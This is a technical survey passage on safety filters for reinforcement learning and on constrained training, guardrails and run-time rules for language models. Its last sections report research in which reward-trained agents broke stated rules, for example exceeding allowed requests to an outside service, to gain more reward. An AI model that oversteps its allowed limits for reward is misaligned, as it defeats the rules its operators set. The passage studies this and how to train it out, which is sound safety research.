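The calculation is simple if a safety measurement changes linearly with the action. Suppose a robot's battery is at 75 degrees, and full power on its two motors would heat it by 3 and 4 degrees in the next step. The limit is 80 degrees. The policy proposes full power on both motors, a = (1, 1), which would bring the battery to 82. With g = (3, 4), the nearest allowed action is

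a − g × (predicted temperature − limit) / ‖g‖² = (1, 1) − (3, 4) × 2/25 = (0.76, 0.68).

If the designer lowers the limit to 79, the same formula gives (0.64, 0.52) at the next step. This filter needs only a model of how an action affects the next measurement.

A filter that looks only one step ahead can act too late. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that many such methods assume a safe next state will always offer another safe action. A car driving towards a cliff breaks this assumption. If it is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. When the edge is 30 metres away, the car passes a check one second ahead because it will still be on solid ground, but it can no longer stop in time.

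### Handing over to a backup policy

Wagener and colleagues' own filter, SAILR, relies on a backup policy μ, such as one that brakes. A critic Q(s, a) estimates the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes action a and the backup policy then takes over. The filter intervenes when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where Q(s, μ) is the probability of failure if the backup policy takes over immediately, and η is a small threshold. Suppose the backup policy would fail with probability 0.01 now and 0.05 after the proposed action. With η = 0.02, the filter intervenes. If the backup policy would fail with probability 0.9 in either case, the filter lets the action through, because intervening would not help.

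During training, each intervention ends the episode from the learner's point of view and gives it a penalty of 1. The policy therefore learns to avoid interventions, and the designer may later be able to remove the filter. In tests with a point robot and a half-cheetah, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than CPO and a primal-dual method. One simple filter for the half-cheetah, which checked only a predicted height, prevented every violation in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. Filters that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without them.

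Wagener and colleagues also prove that, even with an exact critic, the tolerance allowed at each step can accumulate. The filtered policy's failure probability can exceed the backup policy's by up to η/(1 − γ), where η is the filter's threshold and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 allows up to 10 extra percentage points, and a threshold of 0.01 allows up to 100, so the bound no longer provides any guarantee.

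The table compares what the designer has to provide for each filter.

| Filter | Knowledge of the environment | Work after a rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | A rough model that covers everything the environment may do | Solve the game again |
| Safety layer | The effect of an action on the next safety measurement | Change the limit, or learn to predict a new measurement |
| Advantage-based intervention | The unsafe states, a backup policy that is safe from the start, and its failure probabilities | Estimate the probabilities again, and perhaps find a new backup policy |

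### A new filter with an old policy

A new filter can enforce a new rule from the next step, but the policy behind it still selects the actions it learned before the rule changed. In the grid below, an agent earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. An episode lasts at most 20 moves. The agent learned to go straight along row 2, for a return of 6, and the designer has now forbidden C2.

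| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | | |
| **2** | Start | | Forbidden | | Goal |

The best route now takes six moves through row 1, for a return of 4. Under the old policy, the agent still moves from A2 to B2 and then tries to enter C2. If the filter makes it wait instead, and waiting counts as a move, the agent stays at B2 until the episode ends, for a return of −20.

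If the filter sends the agent up to B1, the outcome depends on which way the policy learned to go from there. Under the old rule, going right first and going down first were equally short routes to the goal. A policy that learned to go right first reaches the goal in six moves. One that learned to go down first returns to B2, which the filter allows, and is then sent up again, so the agent moves back and forth until the episode ends. All these agents obey the new rule. Retraining the policy with the new filter in place would teach it the route through row 1.

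Some rule changes leave the agent with no safe action. Suppose B1 is a wall and the agent is a vehicle that can neither stop nor reverse. Forbidding C2 then makes B2 a dead end. A shield that plans ahead would keep the vehicle out of B2, but it cannot help a vehicle already there when the rule takes effect.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for rules that change while the agent is running. The designer lists the possible rules in advance, and a program computes one shield for each. When several rules apply, the combined shield allows only actions that all their shields allow. The method then removes dead ends, which can appear even when no single rule creates one. For example, if a state has only two exits and each of two rules closes a different one, the agent must not enter that state while both rules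 apply. With 20 possible rules, the program computes 20 shields in advance instead of one for each of the more than a million combinations.

In tests, a robot discovered obstacles as it moved, and each obstacle added a rule. Preparing the shields took a few minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times as fast as computing a new shield from scratch. The robot never collided. The safety guarantee holds only if the model covers the robot's possible movements and the obstacles stand still.

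When a new shield does not cover the robot's current state, Corsi and colleagues keep the previous shield, which is safe because it treated everything beyond the robot's sensors as forbidden. This does not work when people change a rule without warning. If the new rule forbids the place where the robot stands, a robot that keeps the old shield will break the new rule for a while. Advance notice would give the robot time to move to a state that the new shield covers.

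### Filters that adapt to a changed environment

Most "adaptive" filters adjust to changes in the environment, or to better knowledge of it, while the safety goal stays the same. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu et al., 2025) uses the example of a train that must stop before a point e. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could do so for one control cycle and still brake in time. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown, so it is uncertain how strongly the train will brake.

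An expert must first write the model and prove that the shield is safe for any valid bounds on θ and φ. The train then tightens the bounds as it measures its own acceleration. Suppose it travels at 20 metres per second and can command a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. With the bounds θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.1, the worst-case braking rate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the shield must allow 400 metres for stopping. Once measurements show that θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0.05, about 235 metres is enough. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes normally distributed measurement noise of known width.

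Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, but a new rule can do so. The network's scheduler sets the train's stopping point, e. The proof treats e as a variable, so the same shield works for a new value if the train can still stop in time. If the scheduler moves e to 200 metres ahead of a train that needs 235 metres to stop, no action is safe.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider robots whose mass, friction or gravity changes between episodes without any signal. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned from 1,000 earlier episodes. The robot recalculates the weights from its recent movements, so it needs no retraining. The filter works as follows:

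1. If the robot is too far from any hazard to reach one in a single step, the filter lets the policy act.
2. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead.
3. It subtracts a margin, based on recent prediction errors, from each predicted safety value.
4. It picks at random from the safest actions that still have a positive value. If there are none, it takes the least dangerous action.

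Kwon and colleagues combined the filter with a training method that discourages risky actions and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each. The full check ran on 7 to 29 per cent of steps, and episodes took 5 to 45 per cent longer to compute. Under physical conditions outside the training range, the combined method kept costs low and achieved competitive returns, although the methods it was compared with received the true physical parameters as inputs.

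If safety values change smoothly, the theorem limits the average cost per step to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε accounts for steps without a safe action. Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2 per cent. Even if a safe action always exists (ε = 0), the bound allows a cost of 20 in 1,000 steps, not far below the usual limit of 25. With ε at 5 per cent, it allows 69.

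Two papers from 2026 present methods that try to predict changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, May 2026) introduces LILAC+, which helps a simulated car merge onto a highway. LILAC+ describes the context by traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise, and uses past changes to forecast the next context. Its filter requires larger gaps when dense traffic is forecast, and becomes stricter still if conditions are changing faster than it has recently been able to handle.

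| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

The fixed constraints already removed 97 per cent of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the rest, but earned 8 per cent less reward. It read the current context directly from the simulator, so the test does not show how well a real car could recognise that context.

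*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, September 2026) describes a method that infers the context from the first moves of each episode, forecasts later contexts, and surrounds each forecast with a region of uncertainty. The filter then tests many sequences of actions in a simple model of the car and rejects those in which the gap to another vehicle could become too small. If no sequence remains, the car takes a cautious action such as braking.

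On the same merging task, with a 30 per cent chance of new conditions in each episode, the collision rate was 17.5 per cent without a filter and 6.7 per cent with a fixed constraint. Using only the current context reduced it to 2.7 per cent. Adding forecasts alone reduced it only slightly further, to 2.0 per cent, but the version with the calibrated uncertainty region had a rate of 0.2 per cent and the highest reward of the five. The paper also reports success on other road layouts, but its figures for the highway layout exactly match the averages of its merging results. This suggests an error, so the evidence from other layouts is weak.

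None of these filters could discover that a city has banned overtaking. Somebody has to enter the ban as a rule.

### Limits on each step and limits on the total

A filter checks one action at a time, whereas a CMDP limits an expected total, so the two can conflict. The delivery vehicle's limit of 7 averages 0.7 per step, since the discount weights add up to 10. A filter with this per-step limit permits medium speed (0.5) but forbids fast driving (1), so the best reward falls from 8.8 to 8. Raising the per-step limit to 1 permits fast driving at every step, which exceeds the limit on the total.

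LILAC+ recalculates its per-step limit as it goes. The simplest version divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, the first limit is 0.025. If every unsafe step costs 1, as in many Safety Gym tasks, the filter blocks all unsafe steps until about 25 steps remain, then allows every step to be unsafe.

A filter can instead check whether the remaining budget covers the action and everything that must follow. Suppose the vehicle learned to drive fast all the time under a limit of 10, and the limit drops to 7. The filter permits fast driving while the budget covers it and otherwise substitutes the fastest speed the budget does cover. The vehicle drives fast for 11 steps and mostly slowly after that. This keeps every run within the limit and earns a reward of about 8.2. If the limit drops to 3 instead, the vehicle earns about 5.9, compared with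 6.4 for the best policy. The vehicle obeys both new limits without further training, but earns 6 to 9 per cent less reward than the best policy.

The vehicle can always switch to driving slowly, which incurs no cost. In most tasks, even the safest way to continue has some cost, and the filter needs an estimate of it, such as the output of BCRL's cost critic. The Lyapunov method's allowances serve a similar purpose when the limit applies to average cost.

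## Constraints and changing rules in language models

A CMDP can also describe how a language model writes a reply. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each action adds a token to the text, so the transitions are known exactly, but there are far too many states to list. Researchers can also treat the whole reply as one action, since helpfulness and harm usually depend on the complete text. A reward model, a neural network trained on people's judgements, scores how helpful the reply is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is.

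Exploration is less dangerous for language models than on a factory floor, because the public never sees the harmful replies a model writes during training, although the crowdworkers who label those replies have to read them.

### Training under a learned cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added constraints to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models on people's preferences. Crowdworkers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared replies to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful.

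The cost model learns from both the labels and the comparisons. It should give harmful replies a positive cost, harmless replies a negative one, and the more harmful of two replies the higher cost. The difference between two replies' costs determines the predicted probability that people will find the first more harmful. If the costs are 2 and −1, that probability is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95 per cent.

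Dai and colleagues first state the rule as a cost of at most 0 for every possible reply. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limit the mean instead:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d.

Harmless replies have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the mean cost. If every harmless reply had a cost of −1 and every harmful reply a cost of 1, a model could meet a limit of 0 with half of its replies harmful. To allow only 2.5 per cent, the limit would have to be −0.95. The mean also depends on the prompts, just as feasibility in other CMDPs depends on the starting distribution. A model that meets the limit on everyday questions may exceed it when more users ask for something dangerous.

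Training uses PPO and the usual primal-dual loop. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ × (mean cost − d).

This keeps λ positive, but a small λ grows slowly. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 2, λ needs about 46 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, whereas the plain rule needs five. A model that has been safely under its limit for a long time has a small λ, so it would respond late to a stricter limit.

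Dai and colleagues applied the whole procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each round they collected new replies and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The share of replies that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. People also rated the final model more helpful than the original, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, they would prefer the final model's reply about 89 per cent of the time.

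The fall in harmful replies is not all due to the constraint, since each round also added data. A comparison with fixed penalties isolates the constraint's effect better. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none improved helpfulness and harmlessness together as well as the adjustable multiplier did. They used GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, as the judge.

### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

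Later researchers have mostly changed the optimisation or the form of the constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multiplier but changes the updates to both the policy and the multiplier to damp the oscillations of the standard primal-dual method.

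*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three other successors. HC-RLHF requires the model to be safe with high confidence, not just on average in the training data. RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of its mean. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without a reinforcement learning loop.

All three change the language model's weights. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. A standard result explains why this is possible. RLHF usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, π₀. With that penalty, the best policy is

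π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × exp((reward − λ × cost) / β).

Suppose β is 1 and the original model is equally likely to give a harmful reply, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a harmless one, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If the limit on the mean cost is 0, λ must be 0.5, and half of the replies are harmful. Tightening the limit to −0.5 raises λ to about 1.05 and reduces the harmful share to a quarter, but changes nothing else in the formula. Each λ gives exactly one policy, whereas the delivery vehicle's multiplier of 0.4 fitted several. The formula is much harder to apply to a real model, because nobody can list every possible reply.

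The cost model has changed less. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) tests a new algorithm on the 2023 formulation, using the cost model that Dai and colleagues' group released.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Ray and colleagues responded to the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying human values. They proposed learning costs from people, and they conjectured that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety rules easier to learn. One of their examples was a question-answering system that must not give misleading answers about medical emergencies. Learned cost models make it possible to test their response.

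The labelling results partly support the conjecture. Workers agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers also approved more of the separate labels. But workers still disagreed about safety a third of the time, so the cost model has no single human standard to learn.

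Dai and colleagues measured how well their cost models matched the labels on test data:

| Cost model | Picks the more harmful reply | Tells harmful from harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| Trained on all rounds | 70.4% | 85.8% |

Accuracy in the last column fell when prompts written to provoke harm were introduced, which suggests that the first round's 95.6 per cent came from easier cases. An accuracy of 86 per cent is also too low to measure rare harm. If the model trained on all rounds was wrong equally often on harmful and harmless replies, it would flag about 16 per cent of the final chat model's replies as harmful, although people judged only 2.45 per cent to be so.

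Optimisation makes a cost model's errors matter more. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible replies, of which 50 are harmful with a reward of 2 and 50 are harmless with a reward of 1. A cost model that misses 14 per cent of the harmful replies classes seven of them as safe. A search for the highest reward among the replies classed as safe will pick one of those seven every time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that plan with learned models, separates this problem from a specification that leaves out a harm. It concludes that a plan can stay within the agent's own cost limit and still do harm, either because the learned model underestimated the true cost or because nobody had written that harm into the rule.

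None of this tests Ray and colleagues' other conjecture, that cost functions transfer between tasks. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in every round, always for single chat replies. The reply to the objection therefore only partly succeeds. People can teach a model a useful cost function, and separating it from the reward helps, but the specification problem remains in the choice of categories, the labels and the cost model's errors.

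### Revising a rule that is stored in weights

Suppose a company has trained a chat model to refuse all questions about illegal drugs, and now wants it to explain how to recognise an overdose. If the old rule is stored in a cost model and in the chat model's weights, the company has three jobs:

1. **New labels.** A looser rule can only turn harmful replies into harmless ones, so workers need to recheck only the replies labelled harmful. A stricter rule requires them to recheck the ones labelled safe. They also have to review comparisons between replies that the change affects.
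2. **A new cost model.** The company retrains it on the corrected labels and tests it on cases near the new boundary. If the old chat model always refused, the data may contain no good answers about overdoses, so somebody has to write or generate some.
3. **New training.** The chat model practises under the new costs until its replies change.

The first job is harder than relabelling the delivery vehicle's log, because a program can recalculate the cost of a speed, but interpreting a revised sentence requires judgement. Changing only the limit d would require neither new labels nor a new cost model.

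OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. The guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The revision also changes the order of priority between conflicting instructions, adjusts some default behaviour and removes much of the detailed guidance on style (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

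In CMDP terms, removing a section of OpenAI's Model Spec resembles dropping a constraint and adjusting a default resembles changing a cost function, but the document contains no numerical limits. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, despite many edited lines. Anyone turning such a revision into labels would first have to work out which edits change the right answer to any prompt.

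OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. OpenAI has not made public how it trains revisions into its models, but its statement shows that publishing a rule and getting a model to follow it are separate steps.

### Rules that a model reads at run time

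Unlike the robots in earlier sections, a language model can take a written rule as input. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow a "safety config", a description of allowed and forbidden content that an authorised user places in the system prompt. A games company might permit bloody fight scenes but not severed limbs, and it can change this rule by editing the text.

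This works much like a limit-conditioned policy, except that a paragraph states the rules instead of a number, and it also needs training on a range of rules. Zhang and colleagues defined eight categories of risk. Allowing or forbidding each one gives 256 combinations, and wording each combination in ten ways gives 2,560 configs. They matched prompts with configs and scored replies with three penalties: a large one for forbidden content, a medium one for not answering, and a small one for risky content that the config allows. The model learned to prefer replies with lower penalties.

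The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,200 prompts. The new configs involve weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers left out of training. The filter in the last row is the same model, which checks its own reply and refuses if it finds a violation.

| Method | Known configs: helpful and safe | Known configs: helpful but unsafe | New configs: helpful and safe | New configs: helpful but unsafe |
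|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config and five examples in the prompt, no extra training | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained on configs | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| Trained on configs, with filter | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Training roughly doubled the share of replies that were both helpful and safe, even under new configs. It also nearly tripled the share that helped with something forbidden. Zhang and colleagues combine the two in a single score, in which a helpful reply adds to the score if it is safe and subtracts the same amount if it is unsafe. This sets a fixed exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, which a CMDP is meant to avoid. Under new configs, the unfiltered model scores higher than the filtered one (0.293 to 0.274), although the filter halves the violations. A company with a 5 per cent limit on violations would have to choose the filtered model.

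The written rule can also be given to a separate classifier that filters another model's replies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a policy and a piece of content, reason about them in words, and decide whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI explains that an ordinary classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy requires retraining.

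The flexible version needs more computation, and OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of all computation in some of its recent launches. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once. The larger model judged 46.3 per cent of the items correctly under every policy, against 32.5 per cent for the model it was built from. This is a strict test, since a classifier that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five policies would score only 47 per cent if its errors were independent. Even so, the result is too low to assume that a new set of policies will work as written.

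An organisation's rules are sometimes unwritten. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, a model that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions, that learns such rules from reports of its own mistakes while its weights stay fixed. After each day, another model turns the reports into general rules in plain language. Where similar cases have different correct answers, the system adds narrower rules about what distinguishes them.

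LiSA counts the cases that confirm or contradict a general rule, and calculates a lower bound that the rule's true accuracy exceeds with 95 per cent probability. The guardrail may use the rule only if this bound is at least 0.55. Without contradictions, four confirmations give a bound of 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule needs at least five.

In simulations of five to ten days on three sets of privacy and safety cases, the guardrail's average F1 score rose from 0.818 to 0.962. A score of 1 would mean that it caught every unsafe case and allowed every safe one. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, the score was still 0.917, compared with 0.854 when the guardrail used every rule regardless of evidence.

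These simulations do not show how LiSA copes with a revised rule, because the correct answers never changed. LiSA could be slow to adapt, since a rule with 15 confirmations drops out only at the sixth contradiction. An administrator who knew about the change could edit the rule's text in memory instead. The formal guarantee is also weak. At the default settings, it limits the expected error of a general rule to (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50 per cent, the error rate of a coin toss. Kim and colleagues say that their results do not guarantee the behaviour of the whole system, and they do not claim calibrated control over wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

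### Rules that change during a task

When an agent works on a task for hours, the rules may change before it finishes. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (November 2026), Shen built tasks of this kind for a 4-billion-parameter model. The agent can complete each training task within the rules, but it gets more reward by breaking them. For example, it can complete more computing jobs by sending more requests to an outside service than it is allowed.

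Shen trained one version of the agent on task reward alone and another with a penalty of 1 for any episode that contained a violation. Unlike the can-collecting robot's rule, the agent's rule allows no violations, so a fixed penalty works as long as it exceeds the extra reward from breaking it.

When the allowance was restricted, the agent trained only on reward broke the rules in 75 per cent of attempts, up from 27 per cent before training, even though the instructions stated the rules. The agent trained with the penalty broke them in 8 per cent. It usually used a larger allowance when the instructions gave it one. In one pair of otherwise identical tasks, it raised its requests from 9 to 17 without a violation, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

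Shen then gave both agents tasks in which the rules changed partway through. In one, the agent prepares a product for release and obtains a passing test report. The owner then changes the validation rule, and a later review changes what the approval must cover. The product is still correct, but the old report and approval are no longer valid. On 32 new tasks of this type, the reward-only agent finished without a violation in 53.1 per cent of attempts and the penalty-trained agent in 89.1 per cent. Both completed all the real work, so checking only the product would have shown no difference between them.

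The agents did worse when an approval, which looks like permission to proceed, itself created new requirements. The reward-only agent finished without a violation in 27.1 per cent of attempts, and the other agent did so in 62.5 per cent.

Neither agent had trained on tasks with changing evidence or approvals, so the results show that the habit of checking current requirements can carry over to new kinds of tasks. The evidence comes from one small model in artificial tasks with clearly stated rules, with only 48 to 64 attempts per agent in each of these tests. Shen expects violations to be harder to detect in longer tasks where users leave more unstated.

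### A cost limit or an instruction

The methods that adapt most easily to a new rule do not set a limit on how often the model breaks it.

| Method | Where the rule is | What a new rule requires | What has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Cost model and weights | Labels, cost model, training | Mean predicted cost |
| LARA | Cost model and multiplier | Labels and cost model, or only a new multiplier if just the limit changes | Mean predicted cost |
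| Safety configs | Prompt | New text | Nothing |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Classifier's prompt | New text | Nothing |
| LiSA | Guardrail's memory | Reports or an edited entry | Nothing |
| Shen's penalty-trained agent | Instructions and messages | A new message | Nothing |

Even the first two methods limit predicted harm rather than actual harm. For the other four, researchers have measured violation or error rates, but no setting lets a designer require a rate below 1 per cent, so the designer can only write the rule and test how well the model follows it.

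The designer also has to repeat the test after each change to the rule. A robot's old test episodes remain valid when only its limit changes, but a language model that reads its rule behaves differently when the text changes, even though its weights stay the same.
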